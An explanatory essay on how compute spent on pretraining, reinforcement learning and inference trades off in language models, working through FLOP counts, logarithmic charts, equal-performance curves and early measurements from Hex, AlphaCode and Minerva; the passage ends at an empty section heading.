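# Comparing inference compute with pretraining and reinforcement-learning compute: exchange rates and task difficulty

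## Three ways to spend compute on a language model

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a computer program that learns from text to predict what comes next. Its capability depends heavily on compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train and run it. A developer can add compute in pretraining, when the model learns from a huge amount of text; in reinforcement learning (RL), when it attempts tasks and receives a reward for success; or at inference, when the finished model answers a question. An exchange rate between two of these is the factor by which one must be multiplied to raise the model's score as much as multiplying the other by a stated factor would.

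A developer with ten times more compute than it had for its last model can pretrain a larger model, do more RL training, or keep the model it has and let it work longer on each task. OpenAI faced a version of this choice in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training (RL and the other stages that follow pretraining) on a smaller model. Until then, developers had typically spent about 100 times more on pretraining than on post-training. By Epoch AI's rough figures, new post-training techniques let a developer spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training and get the same overall performance that had previously taken $200 million and $2 million.

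That answer soon became outdated. OpenAI has since published a chart of its models' pretraining performance. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, took it to show that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The best choice also seems to depend on how much compute a developer has already used. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on chess games instead of ordinary text, which made it practical to try many ways of splitting a compute budget. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

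### The stages of training

A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, each about the length of a short word. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, split 16.2 billion words into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. The model consists of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the text so far. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training program then adjusts every parameter slightly to make the actual next token more likely. This happens trillions of times. Developers track the result with pretraining loss or perplexity. Both measure how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

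RL training comes after pretraining and uses tasks instead of passages. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the model's answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not (Raschka 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). Training then makes whatever led to the rewarded answers more likely. In the published recipe for R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the reward depended only on the final answer and its format, but the model still learned to write out intermediate steps, backtrack and correct itself. This written working is called the chain of thought, and a model that produces one before answering is called a reasoning model.

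Pretraining loss does not measure any of this later learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the numbers behind it. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, but on Anthropic's index of general capability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores lower than o1, at 137. Because o1 also writes a long chain of thought before it answers, some of its 15.5-point gain over GPT-4o comes from inference compute rather than RL. RL and extra inference compute tend to be used together like this, which makes it hard to measure the effect of either alone.

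### Counting the operations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Most of what follows relies on two approximations given by Kaplan and colleagues. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.

- Generating one token takes about 2N FLOPs, because the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition.
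- Training takes about 6ND FLOPs. For each token the model first makes its prediction, at 2N, and a backward pass then works out how every parameter should change, at roughly twice that cost. The sum is 6N per token, over D tokens.

Chinchilla, for example, the model described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs. Generating a token takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOPs, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1.4 × 10^14, and the training run used as much compute as 4.2 billion such answers. If every answer came with a 100,000-token chain of thought, 42 million answers would use as much compute as training.

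Training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one, whatever the size of the model. Inference compute therefore equals pretraining compute once a model has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which is 4.2 trillion for Chinchilla. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the company generates around 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, Chinchilla would generate 4.2 trillion tokens in six weeks.

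RL training uses compute both to generate attempts and to learn from them. Generating takes 2N FLOPs per token and learning takes another 6N, so RL takes about 8N FLOPs per token if the developer trains on every attempt.

The 2N figure increasingly underestimates the compute per token as the text gets longer, because each new token also requires computation over all the earlier ones. Kaplan and colleagues left this out because they worked with passages of only 1,024 tokens. By their formula, the extra compute as a fraction of 2N is the length of the text in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers it carries along for each token). With a width of 8,000, a token that comes after 96,000 others takes twice as much compute as 2N implies. Newer methods reduce the extra compute, but a very long chain of thought still takes somewhat more than the 2N figure implies.

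6ND also doesn't determine how large a model should be, since a developer can reach the same total with a big model and little text or a small model and a lot. The usual rule of thumb since Chinchilla is about 20 training tokens per parameter. Under this rule, ten times more pretraining compute means a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times more text. The larger model also uses about 3.2 times more inference compute for every token it generates. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how many developers instead deliberately train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because it will need less compute to run.

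### Serial and parallel inference

The simplest way to use more compute at inference is to have the model write a longer chain of thought. Developers now offer this as a setting. According to Raschka, the GPT-5.6 models of July 2026 came in three sizes, each with five or six levels of reasoning effort. A model can also work for longer using tools. It writes a command, such as one to run a program or search the web, other software carries it out, and the model reads the resulting text before continuing. Both methods are serial, meaning each step builds on the ones before, so the model can notice and fix errors. Tools can also supply information the model never learned.

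Parallel inference means making many separate attempts at the same task and choosing among them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1, with one attempt per problem, solved 74% of the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and picking from 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

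When a model generates many candidate answers, it matters a great deal how well the final ones are chosen. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many candidate programs and submitted the 50 it rated most promising. These earned 213 points, while 50 picked at random would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold, without having to choose among its candidates, because the contest's judging did the selection. Few tasks outside contests come with a judge that will evaluate 10,000 attempts.

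On the 2N count, 64 attempts of 10,000 tokens use the same compute as one attempt of 640,000. The 64 attempts can run in parallel and finish in the time it takes to generate 10,000 tokens, but none of them can build on another's results. Some products combine parallel and sequential generation. GPT-5.6's "Ultra" setting divides the work among four copies of the model to finish sooner.

All of this concerns compute per task. A company can also double its total inference compute by running twice as many copies of a model, as in Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*. Exchange rates don't include this kind of growth, which doubles the output without improving any single answer.

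### One-off and per-use costs

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference on every use, so more customers spread the cost of training but not of inference. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) centres on this contrast. Whether it makes sense to spend on training or inference therefore depends on how often the task will come up. For a single open problem in mathematics, even a very large amount of inference costs little compared with a new training run. If a hundred million people ask a question every day, spending more on training is worthwhile.

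Epoch AI gives the example of a developer that spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If ten times more training would let the developer cut inference tenfold with no loss of quality, it could spend 10 units on each instead, reducing total compute from 101 units to 20. The saving depends entirely on this assumed exchange rate, which has to be measured.

The cost of each use is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model needs, and a larger model may need far fewer. Ted Moskovitz, who leads scaling research at Anthropic, argues in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* that the larger model can therefore be cheaper to use. If compute per token is counted as 2N, a model three times larger that needs a fifth of the tokens uses 40% less compute per answer. Token prices have also been falling quickly, which reduces the cost of each use over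 time.

### Three meanings of "hard"

Claims about exchange rates often include a qualification about hard tasks, and "hard" can mean at least three things. The task may take a skilled human hours or weeks, a given model may rarely solve it in a single attempt, or it may require knowledge or an idea that the model doesn't have. Tasks that are hard in one of these ways are often, but not always, hard in the others.

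Translating a 400-page manual takes a professional weeks, but a current model rarely makes a serious mistake on any page, so the task is long without being difficult for the model. The ARC-AGI puzzles were short but very hard for the language models of 2024, which mostly failed at them. People find these small pattern problems simple, and solving them takes no special knowledge. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) puts the cost of OpenAI's o3 model, at its high setting, at about $3,000 per puzzle, for work that an untrained person would do for $3. Difficulty in this sense always depends on the particular model, so a puzzle can stop being hard when the next model comes out, even though a human still needs the same amount of time to solve it.

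In a 2025 interview with Patel, *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, Sholto Douglas, an RL researcher at Anthropic, similarly distinguished between a task's intellectual complexity and how long it takes. By then, models had reached expert level in competitive programming and mathematics, but they were only beginning to manage long pieces of work. In the interview's example, Claude visibly struggled with Pokémon, a children's game that takes many hours but no rare insight.

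A model can reason for a million tokens without finding a fact that exists only in a paper ledger, while whoever holds the ledger can look it up in a minute. If somebody had put the ledger online, a model with tools might find it, so what counts as missing knowledge depends partly on what the model can access.

OpenAI's results for o1 hint at the same thing. Single-attempt accuracy on AIME problems rose from 9% for GPT-4o to 74% for o1. On a set of difficult biology questions it rose from 62% to 69%, and taking the most common of 64 answers from o1 did not improve on that. One plausible explanation is that the biology questions depend more on knowledge and less on reasoning than the mathematics problems do, although biology also started from a much higher score and had less room to rise.

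Ideas that a model lacks are harder to identify. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki recalls that the company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but got groundbreaking results only when it moved to a model with a markedly better pretraining score. The better model seems to have supplied something that longer work by the older ones had not. The essay does not report how much inference each model received, so this evidence is suggestive at most.

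### Why forecasters want one measure

For years, forecasters could get a fair idea of where capability was going by tracking training compute. Kaplan and colleagues had found that pretraining loss falls smoothly as compute grows, across more than seven orders of magnitude. That measure alone is incomplete now that developers also improve models through RL and inference. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and the turn to RL. To extend such a trend by adding the three kinds of compute together, forecasters need a rate for converting one into another.

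Some regulations apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, but a model below that threshold could perform like one above it by using more compute at inference. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* shows that on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science questions, a model can match a larger one that had ten times the training compute if it uses enough additional tokens.

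*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (August 2024) examined whether a developer with a larger budget should put the extra FLOPs into pretraining or into inference. The question reached a wide audience on 12 September, when OpenAI released o1 and reported that its scores rose steadily both with more RL training and with more time spent on each answer. The two charts showing these results had no numbers on their compute axes.

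## How an exchange rate is calculated

Researchers calculate an exchange rate by measuring how a model's score rises with each kind of compute and comparing the results. They nearly always plot compute on a logarithmic axis, as OpenAI did for o1, and such charts are easy to misread.

### Reading a logarithmic axis

Each step to the right on a logarithmic axis multiplies compute by a fixed factor, usually ten. Suppose a model scores 20% when it spends $1 on each task, 50% at $10 and 80% at $100. With cost on a logarithmic axis, these points form a straight line with a slope of 30 points per order of magnitude (OOM), or factor of ten. Going from 20% to 50% costs an extra $9 per task, and going from 50% to 80% costs an extra $90. A straight line on such a chart therefore means that cost rises exponentially with the score. At this slope, each additional point makes a task about 8% more expensive.

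In an essay for Forethought, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls these log-x charts and argues that they make progress look better than it is. Readers are more used to a logarithm on the vertical axis, as in charts of transistors per chip, where a straight line means exponential improvement. On a log-x chart, a straight line means that steady improvement requires exponentially more compute. Simply trying again and again, known as brute force, produces the same pattern. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force but finds little evidence of it in OpenAI's chart.

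The horizontal gap between two models' lines on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis is the most useful feature for calculating exchange rates. If the model with more training has the same line shifted half an order of magnitude to the left, it reaches every score with about a third of the inference compute. Ord estimated a gap of roughly this size between the preview and final versions of o1 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. He found o3 much harder to compare with o1, because even its low setting used over ten times as much compute as o1's low setting, and nobody had published scores for the two models at the same cost.

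### The equal-performance curve

The full procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a test and a way of counting compute. The unit matters: if ten times more pretraining cuts the tokens a model needs by a factor of ten, but also makes the model 3.2 times larger, the saving in FLOPs is only about 3.2-fold.
2. Train several models with different amounts of compute, run each at several inference budgets, and plot the scores against the logarithm of compute.
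3. Choose a target score and find how much inference compute each model needs to reach it.
4. Plot these pairs of training and inference compute against each other, with both axes logarithmic. The line through them is an equal-performance curve, along which every combination gives the same score.
5. Pick two points on the curve and compare how much one kind of compute rises with how much the other falls.

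The invented scores below come from a model that gains 30 points per OOM of inference and 15 per OOM of training.

| | Training ×1 | Training ×100 | Training ×10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference ×1 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Inference ×10 | 50% | 80% | 110% |
| Inference ×100 | 80% | 110% | 140% |

The three 80% entries lie on one equal-performance curve. Moving along it from the bottom left of the table to the top right, the exchange rate is a 10,000-fold increase in training compute for a 100-fold reduction in inference compute. The pattern cannot hold everywhere, because some entries exceed 100%, which is impossible.

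In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) drew some of the earliest equal-performance curves, using AlphaZero, a program that learns a board game by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before choosing one. For the game of Hex, the curves were close to straight lines: with ten times more training compute, the program needed about fifteen times less search compute to play equally well. The lines ended at a search of a single position, the smallest possible. A language model has a similar limit because it has to write at least the answer.

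Exchange rates should come only from the part of an equal-performance curve where using more of one kind of compute reduces the amount needed of the other. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, found that these curves can bend back, so that a developer uses more of both kinds for the same score. No sensible developer would choose such a combination. It can arise, for instance, when a developer makes a model bigger without adding training compute. The bigger model then sees less text, and beyond some size it needs extra training compute to reach the same score.

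### The ratio of slopes

Filling in a whole grid of training runs is expensive. A shortcut needs only two lines, one for score against inference with training held fixed, and one for score against training with inference held fixed. Let the first rise by *a* points per OOM and the second by *b*. If the two effects add, then

score = starting score + *a* × log(inference) + *b* × log(training),

where the logarithms are to base ten and both kinds of compute are multiples of their starting amounts.

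Multiplying inference by a factor F adds *a* × log F points. Multiplying training by G adds *b* × log G. Setting the two gains equal gives log G = (*a*/*b*) × log F, or

G = F^(*a*/*b*).

With *a* = 30, *b* = 15 and F = 100, the gain from inference is 60 points and G is 100², or 10,000. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord applies the same reasoning to OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3. If one line has half the slope of another, the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude of compute.

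A rate such as "100 for 10,000" applies only to a trade of that size. By the same formula, 10 times more inference is worth 100 times more training, and 3 times more inference is worth 9 times more training. The ratio *a*/*b* is constant, here 2, so it is clearer to say that one order of magnitude of inference is worth two orders of magnitude of training.

Because the ratio is an exponent, small errors in it cause large errors in the rate. Suppose the true value of *b* is 12 instead of 15. The ratio becomes 2.5, and 100 times more inference is now equivalent to 100,000 times more training. If both slopes could be off by 10%, G could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 77,000. For a threefold increase in inference, the same errors give a range of only 6 to 15, so the calculation is much more reliable for small increases than for large ones. Errors of 10% would be modest, because, as Epoch AI points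 out, the slopes for OpenAI's models come from a few points on charts with unlabelled axes.

### When the lines bend

The formula assumes that both lines are straight over the whole range, that the effects add, and that the ceiling and all other compute stay fixed. Straightness is the easiest assumption to check. On a test scored from 0% to 100%, a line can't stay straight over a wide range because it must flatten at both ends, forming an S-shaped curve. In the published charts that Ord examined for Forethought, the lines looked roughly straight only for scores between about 20% and 80%.

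Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe RL training with an S-curve of this form:

score = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

Here C is compute, R is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The same shape can describe inference. On a curve that runs from 0% to 100% and climbs from 20% to 80% when compute grows 100-fold, getting from 1% to 20% takes about 200 times more compute. Extending the straight middle section downwards would give an estimate of about 4 times more.

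An exchange rate stays the same if the inference and training lines flatten by the same proportion, but results between 20% and 80% give no reason to expect that they will. Suppose that near 0% the inference slope falls from 30 points to 3, while the training slope falls from 15 to 6. The ratio of the slopes drops from 2 to 0.5, so 100 times more inference compute raises the score as much as 10 times more training compute, instead of 10,000 times more. Measuring the slopes near 0% directly is also difficult, because on a test of 100 tasks a score of 1% depends on a single success.

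Villalobos and Atkinson extended Jones's work on Hex and found that the rate depended on playing strength. They modelled strength as the sum of two S-curves, one for training and one for search. Weak players needed about 40 times more search to make up for 10 times less training compute, while strong players needed only about 13 times more search to make up for 40 times less training. At perfect play no trade was possible, because larger models alone couldn't reach it and only one combination of training and search minimised both.

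The choice of score also affects how straight a line looks. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) notes that going from 80% to 81% can be much harder than going from 50% to 60%. It uses Elo ratings instead, in which the gap between two competitors gives the odds that one beats the other. On this scale, keeping the best of repeated attempts produces a perfectly straight line. If one competitor makes ten attempts and another of equal ability makes one, each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are 10 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of 400 Elo points. Every tenfold increase in attempts adds another 400.

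Even on this scale, the scores of agents that worked continuously on a problem did not rise in a straight line. Liu and colleagues gave four such agents, including Claude Code and Codex, up to 100 million tokens on each of fourteen open-ended problems. Several at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, but all four were gaining less at the largest budgets.

Switching from percentages to Elo doesn't move an equal-performance curve, because two combinations that tie on one scale also tie on the other. But it does change the slopes used in the shortcut, so both should come from the same scale and the same range of scores.

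### Extending a line beyond the data

A rate of 10,000 covers four OOMs of training compute, and few experiments have tested how well a fitted line predicts over even a small part of that range. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both straight lines and S-curves to two RL runs, then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute, an extension of only about 0.3 OOMs. Within the original range, the two fits were often almost indistinguishable. Beyond it, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included programming levelled off, so the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

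Khatri and colleagues found that fitting a curve of the wrong shape can give an estimate far from the real ceiling. Their longest run levelled off at a score of about 65%. They fitted a power law, the curve usually used for pretraining loss, to data from the first half of the run. The estimated ceiling was 100% or 74%, depending on where they started the fit. An S-curve gave 64.5% in both cases, but this accuracy depended on having a long run. In their chess experiments, Shen and colleagues judged most of their RL runs too short to locate a ceiling and used straight lines as a local approximation.

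### When one kind of compute changes the effect of another

Shen and colleagues also found that models with more pretraining tokens tended to gain more points from each tenfold increase in RL compute, so the effects of pretraining and RL do not simply add. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a lightly pretrained model gains 10 points from each tenfold increase and a heavily pretrained one gains 15. If 100 times more inference compute adds 60 points to both models, matching that gain takes a million times more RL compute for the lightly pretrained model and 10,000 times more for the heavily pretrained one, so a single exchange rate would be wrong for at least one of them.

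Holding other compute fixed is also hard, because RL often makes a model write longer chains of thought. If 100 times more RL raises a score by 30 points, RL appears to add 15 points per OOM. But if the model's answers also become three times longer, and inference adds 30 points per OOM, the extra length accounts for 14 points of the gain. RL alone then contributed only 16 points, or 8 per OOM. With 8 instead of 15 in the formula, matching 100 times more inference takes over 30 million times more RL, rather than 10,000 times more.

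Each figure is useful for a different purpose. A developer who will let the new model write longer answers should use the combined gain of 30 points and count the higher inference bill. A forecaster who adds inference compute separately should use the smaller gain to avoid counting the same improvement twice.

### Scores above the ceiling

Training can also change the ceiling, the score at which more inference compute stops helping. The table gives invented scores for two models, the second trained with ten times more compute.

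| Inference compute | ×1 | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 | ×10,000 | ×100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less training | 10% | 30% | 50% | 58% | 60% | 60% |
| Ten times more training | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 84% | 85% |

To reach a target of 30% or 50%, the model with less training needs ten times as much inference as the better-trained model. The ratio rises to about 40 at 58%, where the better-trained model needs roughly ×25 inference, and to about 300 at 60%. At 70%, no finite amount of inference makes up for the missing training.

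Rearranging the S-curve formula shows why the rate climbs so steeply before it disappears. The compute needed to reach a score S is

C = M × ((S − R) / (A − S))^(1/B).

As S approaches the ceiling A, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the compute needed grows without limit. Above A, the fraction is negative and the equation has no solution. The ratio-of-slopes formula doesn't reflect this limit because it contains no ceiling. With slopes taken from the steep part of each curve, it would give an ordinary number for a target of 70%.

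RL does seem to raise the ceiling on what models can do with more inference. Epoch AI reports that RL has let models complete tasks that earlier models could not complete with any amount of inference, many of them from the evaluation group METR's tests of how long a task an AI can handle. But every experiment stops at some budget, so a model that has not reached the target score by then may have hit its ceiling or may just need more inference. If it fails with 1,000 times more inference, the experiment shows only that the exchange rate at that score is above 1,000 or does not exist.

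### Equal performance and equal cost

An exchange rate gives combinations that perform equally well, and they can differ enormously in cost. Return to the first table, and suppose that the original training run costs $1 million and each answer at the lowest inference setting costs a tenth of a cent. A developer can then reach 80% in three ways:

| Training | Cost of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
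| ×1 | $1 million | 10 cents |
| ×100 | $100 million | 1 cent |
| ×10,000 | $10 billion | 0.1 cents |

The $100 million run saves 9 cents per answer compared with the $1 million run, so it becomes cheaper overall after about 1.1 billion answers. The $10 billion run becomes cheaper overall than the $100 million run after about 1.1 trillion answers.

Combinations between these three can be cheaper. The total cost is the cost of training plus the number of answers times the cost of each. If the straight-line formula holds, the total is lowest when spending on inference is *a*/*b* times the spending on training, or twice as much in this example. For a billion answers, that means spending about $14 million on training and 2.7 cents per answer, for a total of about $41 million. The total is $101 million for the smallest run and $110 million for the middle one.

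Researchers can also fix the compute budgets and look for the best score. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, set one limit on training compute, 6ND FLOPs, and another on inference compute, 2Nk, where N is model size, D is the number of training tokens and k is the number of attempts at each question. Because N appears in both limits, halving it allows twice as much training text and twice as many attempts, but makes the model weaker. In their experiments with more than 100 models, all under a billion parameters, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. This result can help a developer decide what to build, but it isn't an exchange rate, because it compares scores at fixed budgets and doesn't show how much extra inference would make up for a given cut in training.

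## Search and repeated sampling against training: the first measurements

Forecasters still quote exchange rates from two studies that predate the first reasoning models: Jones's 2021 work on the board game Hex, and Villalobos and Atkinson's July 2023 report for Epoch AI, which covered Hex, image recognition, programming and mathematics. Toby Ord later summed up their results as a rule that 1,000 times more inference is worth 100 times more training. If each measured rate held over a 100-fold range of training, matching 100 times more training would take from about 15 to 10,000 times more inference, depending on the rate.

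### Tree search in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones used AlphaZero, a program whose neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program could play the most probable move immediately, or it could use tree search to look ahead first. In tree search, it tries a promising move, runs the network on the new position, tries a promising reply, and keeps extending the most promising lines of play while updating its estimate of each first move. Each position added to the tree is called a node and requires another run of the network, so a search of 100 nodes uses about 100 times the compute of a search of one.

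AlphaZero also searches during training. It plays against itself, and the network learns to predict the moves that the search selected. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes the same loop in AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program. Search makes the network play better than it could alone, training builds that better play into the network, and the next search starts from a stronger network.

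Jones trained about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. All of them used a 64-node search in training. The program MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones set perfect play at zero Elo and measured every player against it. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo, regardless of board size.

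Jones added the comparison with search late, at Jared Kaplan's suggestion. Players trained on the 9×9 board searched from 1 to 512 nodes per move, which produced the rate of 15 times less search for 10 times more training. Jones had expected improving play through search to take much less compute than training, and was surprised that the two traded at such similar factors. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

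Multiplying search and training compute by similar factors can add very different amounts of compute. One of the networks that reached perfect play needs about 500,000 FLOPs per run, so a 64-node search takes 32 million FLOPs per move, and a search 15 times larger adds about 450 million. Raising training compute tenfold to 10^17 FLOPs, Jones's limit for the 9×9 board, adds 9 × 10^16. The extra search compute would reach that amount only after about 200 million moves.

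### Why the trade disappears at perfect play

Villalobos and Atkinson, whose rate for Hex changed with playing strength, fitted the formula

Elo = E + S₁(log C) + S₂(log M),

where C is training compute, M is the number of nodes in the search, E is a constant, and S₁ and S₂ are separate S-curves, each with its own maximum.

For weak players, 40 times more search made up for 10 times less training, or about 1.6 orders of magnitude of search for one of training. This rate held until the players came close to perfect play. It then almost reversed, with 13 times more search making up for 40 times less training (1.1 orders of magnitude for 1.6).

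This can happen because, in the formula, a 40-fold cut in training loses only a few points of Elo near the top of the training curve. If the search curve is still steep there, a modest increase in nodes wins those points back. The change set in at around −500 Elo, where a player would win about 5% of games against a perfect opponent. Above that level, players could no longer improve by scaling up the model alone and had to search more nodes. A plausible reason is that a network judging a position without search sometimes misses a winning sequence that a search would find. At perfect play, both curves must be at their maximum, so cutting either kind of compute loses strength.

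Jones's chart has the same slope at every level of play, probably in part because Jones let the networks vary more. For each level, Jones looked for the combination that needed the least compute among networks of all shapes and sizes. Villalobos and Atkinson fitted their formula only to networks that grew with training compute according to one rule, which let them isolate the effect of search.

### Five techniques and their spans

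For each technique, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated a span, the range over which a developer could trade training compute for inference compute at a marginal rate better than 6 to 1. The last column shows the direction in which they thought developers in 2023 could still move.

| Technique | Data from | Largest span in training | Largest span in inference | Room to move in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
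| Scaling policy | Language models | 1.2 OOM | 0.7 OOM | More training, less inference |
| Pruning | Image models | About 1 OOM | About 1 OOM | More training, less inference |
| Tree search | Hex | 1.6 OOM | 1.6 OOM | Either way |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | Programming | 3 OOM | 6 OOM | Less training, more inference |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | Programming | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOM | Less training, more inference |

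In the tree search row, the maximum of 1.6 for inference comes from weak players and the maximum of 1.6 for training comes from strong ones, so the two figures are not a one-for-one rate.

Scaling policy is the balance between model size and training text. Because training takes 6ND FLOPs and generating a token takes 2N, a developer who fixes both has also fixed D, at a third of training compute divided by inference compute per token. Villalobos and Atkinson substituted this into the Chinchilla formula for pretraining loss,

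L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where E, A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to data. In their estimate, a developer can make a model 5 times cheaper to run by spending 16 times more on training. Starting from the usual 20 tokens per parameter, that would mean training on about 8,000 tokens per parameter. The trade runs out because extra text reduces only the last term. However much text a small model sees, its loss can't fall below E + A/N^a.

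Pruning removes parameters from a trained model. In the version that Villalobos and Atkinson studied, the developer sets the smallest 20% of the parameters to zero, returns the rest to their starting values, trains again, and repeats. Each round takes less compute than the last because the model is smaller. Pruning a model to a tenth of its original size takes about 4.5 times the original training compute, and it did not hurt performance in the largest models they examined. They suspected that those models had been too large for their data, in which case pruning would save less in other models.

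A developer can combine techniques. In Hex, changing both the network size and the search saved nearly the sum of what each change saved alone. Villalobos and Atkinson expected this to be unusual. For example, pruning and scaling policy both shrink the model, so using one reduces what the other can save. They put the limit on combined savings at two to three orders of magnitude, except on tasks where checking an answer takes little compute.

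### What cheap checking is worth

The largest span in the table, a million times more inference for 1,000 times less training, comes from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. As described in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the system wrote up to a million programs per problem. It ran them on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% but could still leave tens of thousands. AlphaCode then grouped programs that behaved alike and submitted one from each of the largest groups, up to ten in total.

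With ten submissions and without the grouping step, the 41-billion-parameter model solved 16.9% of the validation problems from 1,000 samples, 23.9% from 10,000, 28.2% from 100,000 and 31.8% from a million. The gain from each tenfold increase fell from 7 points to 3.6. The gains stayed closer to constant when the researchers counted a problem as solved if any sample was correct. Larger models also gained more from each tenfold increase, so the number of samples a smaller model needed to match a larger one grew faster than the larger model's own. The 9-billion-parameter model needed no more samples than the 41-billion one to reach 16.9%, but interpolation between the reported scores suggests it needed about twice as many to reach 24% and three times as many to reach 30%. It still used less compute in total at these scores, because each of its samples took roughly a fifth as much.

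Villalobos and Atkinson fitted separate curves to these two ways of scoring. When only ten programs could be submitted, they found that 28 times more inference replaced 10 times more training, and that more samples eventually stopped helping. For unlimited checking, they used a curve that always reaches 100%, which assumes the model would solve every problem given enough attempts. Much of the difference between the two spans depends on that assumption. They also extended this curve to twice the range of their data and said they had low confidence in the result. Their figures for the training saved vary between three and four orders of magnitude.

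They were also cautious because, in data from Minerva, a language model for mathematics, the share of problems with at least one correct sample seemed to level off. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), which introduced Minerva, describes the same measure as still improving slowly. The two readings lead to very different exchange rates at a million samples, but Minerva's data on MATH, the harder test, stopped at 256 samples per problem.

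Minerva's results also show how much checking a few answers can help. On MATH, the 62-billion-parameter model scored 43.4% when it submitted its most common answer. The 8-billion model, nearly eight times smaller, scored only 25.4% this way, but 47.6% when a problem counted as solved if any of its five most common answers was correct. On a set of easier word problems, the small model with five answers still trailed the large one with one, 56.8% to 67.5%.

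If no exact check exists, a developer can train a model to check answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had a 6-billion-parameter model write 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model to pick the best. They estimated that this improved the score as much as making the model 30 times larger. More samples helped up to about 400, after which the score began to fall, apparently because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the checker rated highly. An exact test, such as a formal proof checker, would not have this problem. Villalobos and Atkinson thought few economically important tasks had such a test, and named hacking and chip design as possible exceptions.

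The same experiment shows that an exchange rate also depends on what the inference is compared with. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that the method used 200 times more inference and improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than 26 times would. The figure of 200 is relative to a single answer from the small model, which is the useful comparison for predicting what an existing model could do with more inference. For choosing between a small model and a large one, it is more useful to compare with a single answer from the 175-billion-parameter model in the same study. That answer takes 29 times more compute than one from the small model, so the 100 checked solutions use only about 7 times more compute than it does.

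### Where "1,000 for 100" came from

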